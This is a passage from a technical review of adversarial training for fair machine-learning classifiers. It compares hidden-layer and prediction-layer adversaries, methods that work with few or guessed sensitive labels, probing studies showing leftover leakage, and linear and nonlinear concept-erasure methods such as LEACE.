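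The fourth row shows their own method, which trains a classifier to guess ethnicity from the labelled photographs and accepts a guess only when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. With MFD, this recovered most of what full labelling achieved (a gap of 24.0). Plain guessing did nearly as well where the attribute was easy to see. In a test on celebrity photographs with gender labels for 1% of them, MFD had a gap of 11.4 points with plain guesses and 10.8 with their method, compared with 8.3 when every label was known.

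They also tested adversarial training on the COMPAS records of American defendants. With race labels for 10% of the defendants, at most about 500 people, the gap was 8.5 points when they discarded the unlabelled defendants, 13.2 with their method, 15.7 with random labels and 19.6 with plain guesses. With full labelling it was 12.7. Discarding people gave the smallest gap, but with the other fairness methods it reduced the gap partly by making the model worse. Accuracy fell to about 59% for FairHSIC and LBC, compared with 63% to 67% for the approaches that kept everyone. The paper's appendix reports that their method was fairer than the alternatives in most cases with an adversary. The paper's table of worst-case gaps does not support this, since at every share of labels they tried, at least one alternative had a smaller gap. They acknowledge that adversarial training is sensitive to wrong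 group labels.

One of their results suggests that money for ethnicity labels could instead be spent on more balanced data. They added 73,377 photographs from another collection, chosen for its balance between groups, with age labels but no ethnicity labels. Ordinary training on the larger set reduced the gap from 39.0 to 24.0. In the same comparison, MFD reduced it to 25.0 using the original set with every ethnicity label. Combining the extra photographs with guessed ethnicity labels and MFD reduced it to 19.5.

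### Random samples, volunteers and guesses

Most of these experiments hide labels at random, so the labelled set S is typical of the population but contains few members of small groups. A random 500 of the Adult training records would include about 120 high earners, about 18 of them women. If the developer wanted equality of opportunity for high earners, the adversary would have only those 120 people to learn from. A linear adversary with 128 hidden values as input can generally fit any 120 labels perfectly, so it may learn to recognise those 18 women individually instead of learning what high-earning women have in common.

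Companies often depend on people to volunteer sensitive information. Han and colleagues see being able to rely on these volunteers as an advantage of needing fewer labels. But deleting labels at random doesn't imitate volunteering. If women disclose their gender less often than men and the volunteers are otherwise typical, S has too few women, which balancing corrects. If disclosure also depends on income, this distorts S when it includes both high and low earners, but not when it includes only high earners.

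The problem is more serious when disclosure depends on something the model uses, such as how conventional a woman's career is. Suppose a model correctly classifies 600 of 1,000 high-earning men and 600 of 1,000 high-earning women, so there is no gap. One in ten men discloses his gender, as does one in ten of the women the model misclassifies, but one in five of the women it classifies correctly discloses hers. S then contains 100 men, 60 of them correctly classified, and 160 women, 120 of them correctly classified. The rates in S are 60% and 75%, so the adversary can use a positive prediction as evidence that someone is a woman, and the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to remove a difference that doesn't exist in the population. If the pattern of disclosure persisted and the men's rate stayed the same, the rates in S would become equal when the model correctly classified only 43% of high-earning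 women in the population, and a test set of people who had volunteered their gender would then show an Equality Gap of 0.

When few people disclose a sensitive attribute, the usual remedy is to guess it for the rest. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes several methods that train a classifier on the known labels to fill in the missing ones. Some guesses are very accurate. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a method for improving the fairness of AI assistants that interpret medical images, relies on a model that infers missing details from chest X-rays. On two collections not used in its training, the model scored 0.95 and 0.98 for sex, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and its estimates of age were off by six to seven years on average. Guesses of race from names and addresses are much worse for small groups, as the American health records showed.

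An adversary trained on guessed sensitive labels learns to predict the guesses, including their errors. If the errors are random, they weaken the training but don't change its goal. For example, if two groups are the same size and 10% of the labels in each are flipped, every measured difference between the groups shrinks to 80% of its true size, and a true difference of 0 stays 0.

*FairSplit* (2026), which decomposes the hidden representation to make a classifier fairer, shows roughly how much random label errors matter. Ordinary training on celebrity photographs gave a Parity Gap of 52.8 percentage points. The method cut this to 21.8 with 10% of the sensitive labels missing and to 28.0 with 30% missing. Photographs without a sensitive label still trained the main task, as in the 2017 method. With 10% of the labels flipped, the gap was 28.3, and with 30% flipped, the method had no benefit.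 In this test, one wrong label did about as much damage as three missing ones. The researchers didn't retune the method for the noisier labels, so a stronger fairness penalty might have recovered some of the benefit. In the control with shuffled labels, the whole benefit disappeared.

Systematic errors are worse because they change what the model is trained to equalise. Suppose a classifier labels 400 of 1,000 high-earning women as men because they work in mostly male occupations. The income model correctly identifies 80% of these women as high earners and 50% of the other 600. Its overall rate for women is therefore 62%, the same as for 1,000 high-earning men. But the rate is 50% among the people labelled women and 67% among those labelled men. The adversary detects this 17-point gap and pushes the model to favour women in mostly female occupations.

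Jung and colleagues found evidence that the pattern of a classifier's errors affects fairness. They compared their ethnicity classifier with an artificial one that was equally accurate but made random mistakes, and the artificial one led to a much fairer model. Their method therefore replaces doubtful guesses with random labels. But they also prove that a person with a random label drops out of the fairness constraint, so the model becomes fair only between people whose group is easy to guess. The doubtful cases among their photographs were often badly lit or taken from odd angles. In income records, they would include women in mostly male occupations.

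Cruder guesses can miss a group entirely. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), on compressing training sets without losing fairness, clusters images by their pixels and gives each cluster its most common known label. This kept part of the fairness benefit even with 5% of the labels, but a group that is never the most common in any cluster gets no guessed members.

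### An adversary that needs no sensitive labels

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that trains without the sensitive attribute. Its adversary receives each person's input X and true label Y, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The person's weight in the label loss is that number divided by the average output for all the examples, plus 1. If the outputs for four people are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, their weights are 2.6, 2.6, 1.4 and 1.4. The adversary is trained to raise the weighted loss and the model is trained to lower it, so the weight moves to the kinds of people for whom the model makes the most mistakes. The model is not trained to hide gender, and the method depends on X and Y revealing something about the groups, because otherwise the adversary could not find a group for which the model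 performs badly.

This changes the goal from equal rates to the best possible result for the worst-off group, a principle that the paper takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, inequality is acceptable as long as the worst-off group does better. The two goals can favor different groups. On the Adult data, ordinary models are less accurate for men, so a developer who judged groups by accuracy would try to help men, while one who used the Equality Gap for high earners would try to help women.

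Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by how often a model gives a random high earner a higher score than a random low earner. Among groups defined by race and sex in the Adult dataset, this figure rose from 0.867 to 0.881 for the worst-off group and from 0.875 to 0.942 for the smallest group. The overall figure rose from 0.898 to 0.907. Part of this improvement probably has little to do with demographic groups, because the adversary gave extra weight to all high earners, who are scarce in the data, including those the model already classified correctly. When the researchers instead used known groups to set the weights, the figure for the smallest group was 0.883 with weights based on group alone and 0.932 with weights based on both group and income.

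On the COMPAS records, the worst-off group's figure fell from 0.674 to 0.658. The researchers suspect that errors in the records contributed to the drop, since the adversary cannot distinguish the model's mistakes from labeling mistakes. The groups were also harder to infer than in the Adult dataset. A linear model predicted race correctly for 61% of COMPAS defendants, compared with 90% of people in Adult.

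They also compared their label-free method with MinDiff, which penalises differences between groups and needs sensitive labels. MinDiff left a difference of only 0.02 to 0.05 between men's and women's false positive rates across three datasets. But on Adult it scored 0.835 for the worst-off group, lower than with no fairness training. On law school admissions it scored slightly higher than their method, at 0.805 compared with 0.798.

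Evaluating a model trained without sensitive labels still requires those labels. The researchers used race and sex to calculate each group's score, and they acknowledge that a company without such data would struggle to tell whether the method had worked.

### Collecting the labels under European law

European law now gives more organisations a legal basis for collecting these labels. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that provide or use other AI systems and models. Processing is allowed only exceptionally and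 where strictly necessary. An organisation must document why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Gender is not a special category, so ordinary data protection rules apply to it. A small S should be easier to justify as strictly necessary than labels for everyone, but a company that retrains its model after deleting S may have to collect the labels again.

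## Whether the adversary should see the hidden layer or the prediction

Beutel and colleagues give the adversary the hidden representation h, while Zhang and colleagues give it only the model's prediction, plus the true label when the goal is equalized odds. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, a 2021 survey, calls these approaches hidden-layer and prediction-layer debiasing, and notes that their objectives can be nearly the same apart from the adversary's input.

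If h is independent of gender, so is every prediction computed from it, but predictions can be independent of gender even when h is not. Suppose h consists of two numbers, one that predicts income and is unrelated to gender, and one that records gender. If the prediction head gives the gender number a weight of 0, an adversary that receives the prediction can only guess gender, while one that receives h can identify it every time. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased h appears to be a stronger condition than fair predictions, and that it may reduce accuracy.

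Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, trained an adversary on a classifier's output for particle physics, although Wadsworth and colleagues later described Zhang and colleagues' paper as the only existing work to use the output layer. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer wanted a classifier whose scores did not depend on conditions that physicists know only approximately, such as how many other collisions the detector records at the same moment. Only the score mattered to them, so they wrote that constraining an intermediate representation "is not necessary". They also described a version that restricts the adversary's loss to one true label, some months before Beutel et al. (2017). In one of their tests, making the classifier less accurate but more independent of the other collisions increased the expected statistical significance of a discovery.

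### An update that never helps the adversary

Zhang and colleagues also changed the training step. Let G_Y be the gradient of the label loss with respect to the predictor's parameters, and G_Z the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same parameters. Plain gradient negation subtracts a multiple of G_Y − λG_Z. Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of

G_Y − proj(G_Y) − λG_Z

where proj(G_Y) is the part of G_Y that points along G_Z.

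Suppose a predictor has two parameters, with G_Y = (2, 1), G_Z = (1, 0) and λ = 0.2. Plain negation gives the direction (1.8, 1). A small step of size μ against it lowers the label loss by about 4.6μ, but it also lowers the adversary's loss by about 1.8μ. This happens because the quickest way to predict income better is to reveal more about gender, and λ is too small to prevent it. Subtracting the projection of G_Y on G_Z, which is (2, 0), changes the direction to (−0.2, 1). A step against this direction lowers the label loss by only about 0.6μ and raises the adversary's loss by about 0.2μ.

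The modified update is equivalent to gradient negation with a λ that changes at every step. Its effective value is λ + (G_Y·G_Z)/(G_Z·G_Z), which is 2.2 in the example. Plain negation can settle at a compromise where G_Y equals λG_Z and some information about gender remains. The modified update can settle only where G_Z is zero, because the part of G_Y left after the projection is perpendicular to G_Z and cannot cancel it. But the effective λ can become very large as G_Z shrinks, which may be one reason the method is hard to train. When G_Y and G_Z point in opposing directions, a step that improves the label prediction also hurts the adversary, and the projection removes that benefit.

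In *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, Celis and Keswani (2019) trained classifiers on the Adult data and on altered copies in which income depended more strongly on gender. The two genders' rates of positive predictions were much closer with the projection than without it. Their adversary's objective also included a direct penalty on the difference in average scores, so this did not test the projection with an adversary alone. When they ran a public implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method on the three copies with the strongest dependence, it predicted "low income" for everyone.

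The projection and the adversary's input are separate choices. A developer could use the projection with a hidden-layer adversary by applying it to the encoder's parameters. This requires computing G_Y and G_Z separately, whereas a gradient reversal layer adds the two gradients at h and passes only their sum back through the encoder.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that the prediction doesn't help the adversary at the end of training by comparing the final model with a predictor that gives everyone the same output. The adversary's final loss can't be higher than its loss without the prediction, because it can always ignore the prediction. Its final loss also can't be lower than its loss against the constant predictor, because the predictor could then raise it by moving towards that constant. A constant output contains no information, so both limits equal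 the loss from guessing, and the final loss must equal it too.

The first half of this argument needs the adversary's loss to be convex in the adversary's own parameters. The second half needs the loss to be concave in the predictor's parameters, so that a small step towards the constant predictor raises it immediately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions mostly don't hold for neural networks. Concavity fails even for the one-number model described earlier, where the loss ln(1 + e^(−vw)) is convex in w, although the conclusion still holds there. The proof also assumes that training converges, but in their list of open problems they describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy", with poor settings leading to quick divergence.

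### Three experiments with a prediction-layer adversary

An artificial example shows how such a model can become fair. The inputs are a person's group r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u that averages one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression learned a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7r, which favours group 1 through both u and r. Training against the adversary for demographic parity produced roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. This second score subtracts group 1's average advantage from the measurement, and u − r has the same distribution in both groups. Using it requires knowing each person's group, which Beutel and colleagues' setting rules out when the model is in use.

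The prediction can be a list of numbers instead of a single number. In a test on word analogies, the model output a word vector, which represents a word's meaning as a list of numbers, and the adversary tried to predict how far that vector pointed in a "gender direction". For "he is to she as doctor is to what?", the ordinary model's closest answers were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". After adversarial training, "nurse" was still first, but "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" came next.

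The largest test used the Adult data, with logistic regression as the predictor and equalized odds as the goal. The inputs apparently included the dataset's sex column. Equalized odds concerns yes-or-no predictions, but computing gradients requires a continuous score, so the adversary had an adjustable setting that could push scores towards 0 or 1. At a tenfold setting, for instance, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98. Zhang and colleagues also increased λ with the square root of the number of steps, while shrinking the predictor's step size faster than λ grew.

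Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates on the test set were:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.0248 | 0.0647 | 0.0917 | 0.0701 | 0.067 | 0.005 |
| False negative rate | 0.4492 | 0.4458 | 0.3667 | 0.4349 | 0.082 | 0.011 |

The gaps closed partly because errors rose. Only the men's false positive rate improved appreciably. Total errors rose from 2,276 to 2,525, mostly because errors for women rose by half, from 385 to 576.

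Zhang and colleagues point out that neither remaining gap is statistically significant. But the test set has only 590 high-earning women, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap in false negative rates runs from about −0.03 to 0.05, so a moderate gap could remain.

The result may also be hard to reproduce. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) tested a version of adversarial debiasing on Adult and reported a demographic parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points. Two penalties applied directly to the model's output gave gaps of 1.3 and 2.1 points, with slightly higher accuracy.

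### A doubtful comparison with the 2017 method

Zhang and colleagues say that they equalised error rates better than Beutel and colleagues had. Their evidence is a row of figures for the 2017 method:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1875 | 0.0308 | 0.1200 | 0.1778 |
| False negative rate | 0.0651 | 0.0822 | 0.1828 | 0.1520 |

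These figures can't describe the 2017 baseline. The false negative rates before debiasing, 0.065 and 0.183, are far below the reconstructed overall rate of about 0.367. On Zhang and colleagues' test set, the "before" rates would give an accuracy of 84.9% and positive predictions for 31% of people, compared with 82.3% and about 24% in the 2017 paper. The gap in false positive rates also widens after debiasing, from 0.068 to 0.147.

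Someone may have swapped the two kinds of error, for example by treating low income as the positive label. The "before" gaps would then be 0.118 for low earners and 0.068 for high earners, both within about 0.01 of the 2017 baseline's. But the model would still miss only 12% of high-earning men and 19% of high-earning women, which is much too low.

The 2017 paper does not report separate error rates for men and women, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain where they got the rates in the row. The comparison is therefore not evidence that a prediction-layer adversary works better than a hidden-layer one.

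### A bound on every classifier built on h

Madras and colleagues had a different reason for giving the adversary h. They imagined a data owner who sells representations to other companies, which then train their own classifiers. Some buyers care only about accuracy, and others might discriminate deliberately. The owner does not control the buyers' predictions and may not know what they will predict. Their method, LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations), is meant to make h safe to sell to all of them.

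For demographic parity, LAFTR scores an adversary a by how often it identifies each group correctly:

score(a) = P(a = 1 | Z = 1) + P(a = 0 | Z = 0) − 1

Guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. The adversary is trained to raise this score and the encoder to lower it. Madras and colleagues prove that the best adversary's score is at least the Parity Gap of any yes-or-no classifier built on h.

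Let c be such a classifier, and suppose it gives positive predictions more often to the group with Z = 1. An adversary can simply copy c, guessing Z = 1 whenever c is positive. Its score is then

P(c = 1 | Z = 1) + P(c = 0 | Z = 0) − 1 = P(c = 1 | Z = 1) − P(c = 1 | Z = 0)

which is the Parity Gap of c. If c favours the other group, the adversary guesses the opposite of c and gets the same result. The best adversary scores at least as high as this one, which completes the proof.

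So if the best possible adversary identifies 70% of men and 60% of women correctly, its score is 0.3, and no buyer can produce a classifier with a Parity Gap above 0.3, even on purpose. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and its score is the sum of the same quantity over the two labels. By the same copying argument, applied to each label separately, the best score is at least the sum of the two Equality Gaps. A weak adversary's score doesn't limit the gap of a buyer's classifier, because it can be lower than that gap.

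The proof also applies to prediction-layer adversaries, because the adversary that copies c needs only the prediction. If it receives nothing else, its best score is exactly the gap of that one classifier, and training against it amounts to adding the gap to the label loss as a penalty, as Madras and colleagues observe. A developer who wants equal rates at one threshold could then use the penalty directly and avoid unstable adversarial training. An adversary that receives the continuous score instead can detect differences between the groups at any threshold.

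### Ten new tasks on health records

Madras and colleagues tested their idea on insurance claims and medical records from more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over 70. The original label was based on the Charlson Index, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within several years. The new tasks were to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for each of ten common groups of medical conditions. The encoder was trained without the labels for these tasks.

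They trained the encoder with an equalized-odds adversary and, like Edwards and Storkey, used a decoder to keep h useful for other tasks. The decoder received the sensitive attribute separately, so h did not have to encode it. They then froze the encoder and trained an ordinary classifier on h for each new task, with no fairness constraint. Their encoder took the sensitive attribute as an input, unlike Beutel and colleagues' encoder, so the data owner has to know it for every patient.

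The table gives the sum of the two Equality Gaps, averaged over the ten tasks, and the accuracy of a probe that predicted the age group from h.

| Model | Average gap | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on each new task | 0.26 | – |
| Encoder with no fairness training | 0.24 | 0.787 |
| Encoder with a fairness penalty on the prediction | 0.23 | 0.784 |
| Encoder with a prediction-layer adversary | 0.25 | 0.786–0.787 |
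| LAFTR | 0.16 | 0.761 |

Madras and colleagues count LAFTR as the fairest on seven of the ten tasks, although its lead on one of them was only 0.001. They report that it improved on direct training by about 20% on average, but the gaps they print for each task imply about 40%. LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other encoders.

The model with a prediction-layer adversary was hardly fairer on new tasks than one with no fairness training, and a probe could predict age from its representation just as accurately. The model had learned to make fair predictions of the original label, but the new classifiers did not use that prediction head. Adding a decoder to this model did not lower the probe's accuracy, so the decoder alone does not explain LAFTR's advantage.

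LAFTR did not remove all the information about age either. The probe's accuracy was 76.1%, about two points better than always guessing the larger age group, which would be right about 74% of the time. Probes on the other encoders beat that baseline by between four and five points.

### One decision or many

For a single decision, the two kinds of adversary allow equally good predictions in principle. A sufficiently flexible encoder could compute the best fair score and pass on nothing else, so h would be as fair as the prediction. Beutel and colleagues' encoder, with its single hidden layer, generally can't do this. A prediction-layer adversary would let the head cancel out differences that remain in h, which would probably preserve some accuracy that a hidden-layer adversary would lose.

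An adversary that receives only the prediction should also need fewer sensitive labels. If it is linear, it has two parameters to learn, compared with 129 for one that receives 128 hidden values, so it is much less likely to memorise a small S. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Madras and colleagues tested this.

Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, used both the hidden layer and the output to train models to choose between treatments or marketing offers at equal rates across groups. They gave the adversary the last hidden layer, arguing that its larger number of dimensions leaves more room to remove sensitive information and keep what is useful. Because adversarial training is unstable, they also penalized the covariance between the output and the sensitive attribute. On two datasets, the adversary and the penalty each reduced unfairness, and the combination reduced it most. On marketing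 data from 64,000 customers, strengthening the penalty steadily narrowed the difference between groups but made the campaign's results somewhat worse. Strengthening the adversary improved fairness only up to a weight of 0.05; beyond that, fairness generally got worse.

A prediction-layer adversary or a direct penalty therefore suits a team that has one known decision to make and will not reuse h. The team could easily break that condition later, for instance by training a new prediction head on the same encoder. *FairNVT* (2026), a study of image and text classifiers, cites *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) for the related point that fair representations and fair predictions do not necessarily occur together.

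A hidden-layer adversary is the better choice for a representation that other people will use, but its score during training is not enough to show that the representation is fair. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested LAFTR on the Adult dataset and on health records, using 20 random training sets for each. They chose settings that kept the Parity Gap below a limit on validation data, but LAFTR often exceeded that limit on test data. This happened more often when a new classifier trained on the representation tried to predict the sensitive attribute itself.

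Their own method reserves a tenth of the training data for a final check. It trains a separate adversary on the rest, then uses the reserved examples to calculate an upper confidence limit on the Parity Gap that this adversary can produce. If this confidence limit is too high, the method returns no representation. In their tests, this kept the gap within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time. The guarantee still assumes that the separate adversary is close to the best possible one.

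## Whether fooling the adversary removes the information

An adversary's failure can mean three things. One particular adversary, with its current parameters, may predict Z no better than chance. Every adversary of the same kind, such as every linear classifier, may fail. Or h may be independent of Z, so that no classifier could succeed. During training, a developer sees only that the current adversary fails, but the argument that the predictions will be fair assumes that h is independent of Z.

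An encoder can fool the adversary without removing gender from h. Suppose the adversary labels every man a woman and every woman a man. Its accuracy is 0%, but anyone who reverses its answers identifies everyone correctly, so h still encodes gender completely. The encoder is trained to increase the adversary's loss, so until the adversary learns to correct its errors, the encoder gains more from misleading it than from hiding gender. If the adversary gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 each time, its loss is 2.30, more than three times the 0.693 it would get by giving each gender a probability of 0.5.

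An adversary accuracy of 50% is also weak evidence that the information is gone from h. In the v-times-w game, the adversary is right about half the time as v and w circle the solution, but a new classifier could predict gender from h at almost any moment. The usual test is therefore to train a new classifier, called a probe, on h after the encoder has stopped changing.

### Probing encoders trained on tweets

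Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on networks trained with a gradient reversal layer. Each network predicted either a tweet's sentiment, labeled from its emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were race, gender and age. The race labels were estimated from users' locations and word choice, so they reflect dialect and are unusually easy to predict from text.

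Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that each attribute was unrelated to the target label. A perfect sentiment classifier's predictions would then reveal nothing about race, and guessing race would be right 50% of the time. The probe had the same architecture as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 300 units, and used the same training and test tweets.

For race under sentiment prediction, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The probe reached 56.0%. The results for all four combinations, in percent, were:

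| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, adversary | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every row. Adversarial training removed 59% of the leakage in the first row but only 16% in the third, where leakage is measured by how far the probe beat chance.

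On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe predicting race from the sentiment encoder's output was even more accurate, at 59.7%. To check whether the encoder had removed information about race only from the tweets it trained on, Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest. The accuracy was 62.2%, so the encoder had not removed the information from its training tweets either.

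The results for gender and age are weaker evidence, because those tweets came from only 436 people. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested the probes on people who were absent from the training data. Accuracy fell to 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still above chance. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, it was mostly close to 50%. Probes on the network without an adversary transferred just as badly in most cases, so the drop shows that a probe can pick up patterns peculiar to one sample, not that the adversary had worked. A fair test therefore needs new people. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the tweets came from a collection with 2.8 million users.

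### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to close the gap in accuracy between the adversary and the probe. For the network trained to predict sentiment while hiding race, they enlarged the adversary's hidden layer to as many as 8,000 units, but the probe's accuracy stayed between 56.2% and 58.1%, no better than with the original adversary. With λ between 0.5 and 3, the probe's accuracy was 56.8% to 60.2%. At λ = 5, the network no longer learned to predict sentiment.

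Using several adversaries with different starting weights worked slightly better. The probe reached 57.4% with two adversaries and 54.8% with five. With ten, the model could not learn the main task. The improvement from 56.0% to 54.8% is small, given a standard error of about half a point on 10,000 test tweets and further variation between training runs.

Some of these changes helped more with gender and age, but none worked best in every case and none removed the leakage. Restarting the adversary at intervals, starting its training early and adding hidden layers did not improve the results further.

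In a more realistic version, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. The probe, still trained on balanced data, reached 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Larger adversaries did worse, leaving the probe's accuracy at 63.8% to 69.4%. Using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%.

### Why the probe succeeds where the adversary fails

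The probe was trained on a fixed encoder for as long as necessary, while the adversary had to learn from an encoder that changed at every step.

Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, describes how the adversary keeps lagging behind the encoder. A poor adversary produces large, uninformative gradients, which change the encoder so much that the adversary is out of date again. Adversaries with more parameters need more batches to converge, which would explain why Elazar and Goldberg gained so little from enlarging theirs.

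Knobbout's remedy scales the negated gradient by how much the adversary beats guessing. With groups of equal size, the factor is 0.2 when the adversary is right 60% of the time and 0 when it is right 50% of the time or less, so training no longer pushes the encoder toward making the adversary always wrong. Knobbout also freezes each encoder after training and trains another on its output, so later encoders cannot recover information that earlier ones removed. In Knobbout's experiments, this hid the attribute better than the basic method and preserved more of the input.

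Apart from delay, leakage can come from an adversary that is too simple, since a linear one misses nonlinear patterns however long it trains. It can also come from limited data, because a word that appears in three of 166,000 tweets gives the encoder hardly any gradient. Elazar and Goldberg found rarer words in tweets where the probes consistently identified the writer's race than in tweets where the probes disagreed. But rare words explain only part of the leakage. When the researchers swapped parts between a leaky network and a better-protected one, most of the leakage followed the part that reads the words in sequence, not the part that stores a vector for each word.

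Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that, under some conditions, an encoder that uses the sensitive attribute scores better on the training objective than one that doesn't, even though the adversary is no more accurate against it. In a made-up example of how this happens, each person has an income feature m and a gender feature p, and the four combinations of m and p are equally common.

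| Person | m | p | h = m | h = m + 0.5p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline high earner, man | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Borderline low earner, woman | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Clear high earner, woman | 2 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Clear low earner, man | −2 | 1 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

With either encoder, the prediction head can classify everyone correctly by the sign of h, and an adversary that predicts gender from that sign is right 50% of the time. But the second encoder, which uses gender, lowers the label loss by moving the borderline cases further from the threshold. It also raises the lowest loss that an adversary multiplying h by a single weight can reach, from 0.55 with the first encoder to 0.67, because adding gender cancels part of the existing link between m and gender. The encoder that uses gender therefore does better on both terms of the objective.

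The proof assumes linear layers on top of a fixed encoder and a loss that rewards distance from the threshold, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those assumptions. To measure how much a classifier relied on an unwanted attribute, they tested its accuracy on examples that break the usual link between attribute and label. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of negations such as "never". Adversarial training reduced the reliance but left much of it. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the attributes, it did not significantly reduce the reliance. Adversarial training also caused a classifier that initially did not use the unwanted attribute to start using it.

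### Erasing the attribute by formula

The main alternative edits a finished representation, with no adversary to train and no λ to tune. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derive the smallest linear edit that stops every linear classifier from learning anything about Z. They prove that linear classifiers can learn nothing about Z exactly when the average h is the same in every group. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's expected loss can't be lower than it would be if each person's h were replaced by their group's average. If those averages are equal, that replacement would give the classifier the same input for everyone, so it couldn't tell the groups apart.

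For an attribute with two values, the edit amounts to fitting the best least-squares prediction of Z from h, then subtracting from each number in h the part that varies with that prediction:

r(h) = h − c × ĝ / Var(ĝ)

Here ĝ is the least-squares prediction, shifted to average 0, and c lists the covariance of each number in h with Z. The edit makes all these covariances 0. Fitting it requires known values of Z, but applying it to a new person does not.

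The guarantee covers only the average scores of linear classifiers, not their yes-or-no predictions or the outputs of nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier example with women at 0 and men at +1 or −1, the group averages are already equal, so the edit leaves the Parity Gap of 0.5 unchanged.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data, the squared size of the remaining difference between groups grows with the ratio of values in h to fitting examples. This is a drawback when the sensitive attribute is known for few people. With 128 hidden values and 500 labelled people, the ratio is 0.26, compared with 0.004 for the full Adult training file.

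Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone who lacks detailed knowledge of how the data arose can extend the guarantee to all nonlinear classifiers without damaging h. In the worst case, h could contain Z in encrypted form, and finding Z would require breaking the encryption.

Later work has produced better nonlinear methods without a comparable guarantee. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the task "largely an open problem". Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually and track how much usefulness the representation loses. For the same protection, their method preserves more usefulness than earlier ones. The loss is smaller for representations from more capable models, which tend to store different kinds of information more separately.

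*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that reaching its training target exactly would defeat every nonlinear classifier. It acknowledges that training on finite data may not reach the target, and uses nonlinear probes and statistical tests on held-out data to measure how close it comes. Similarly, gradient negation has a theorem about the ideal result of training and relies on probes to check the actual result.

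### Leakage among people with the same label

All these methods try to hide the sensitive attribute Z in the population as a whole. He et al. prove that when Z is associated with the target label, a representation cannot hide Z from linear classifiers both overall and among people with the same label, unless it loses its linear information about the label.

After gender is erased from a linear income score, someone who knows a person's income can still use the score to guess their gender. In the Adult dataset, 30.6% of men and 10.9% of women are high earners. Suppose the score averages 1 for high earners and 0 for low earners, whatever their gender. Its average is then 0.306 for men and 0.109 for women. Erasure makes these two averages equal. If the score still separates high from low earners by 1 within each gender, women must now score about 0.2 higher on average than men with the same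 income.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The target label was a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without one. After the LEACE edit, a classifier could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. An auditor could easily conclude that nothing had leaked, because across all images a classifier given only the edited representation predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have.

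Their own variant removes only the differences within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, while leakage within diagnoses stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

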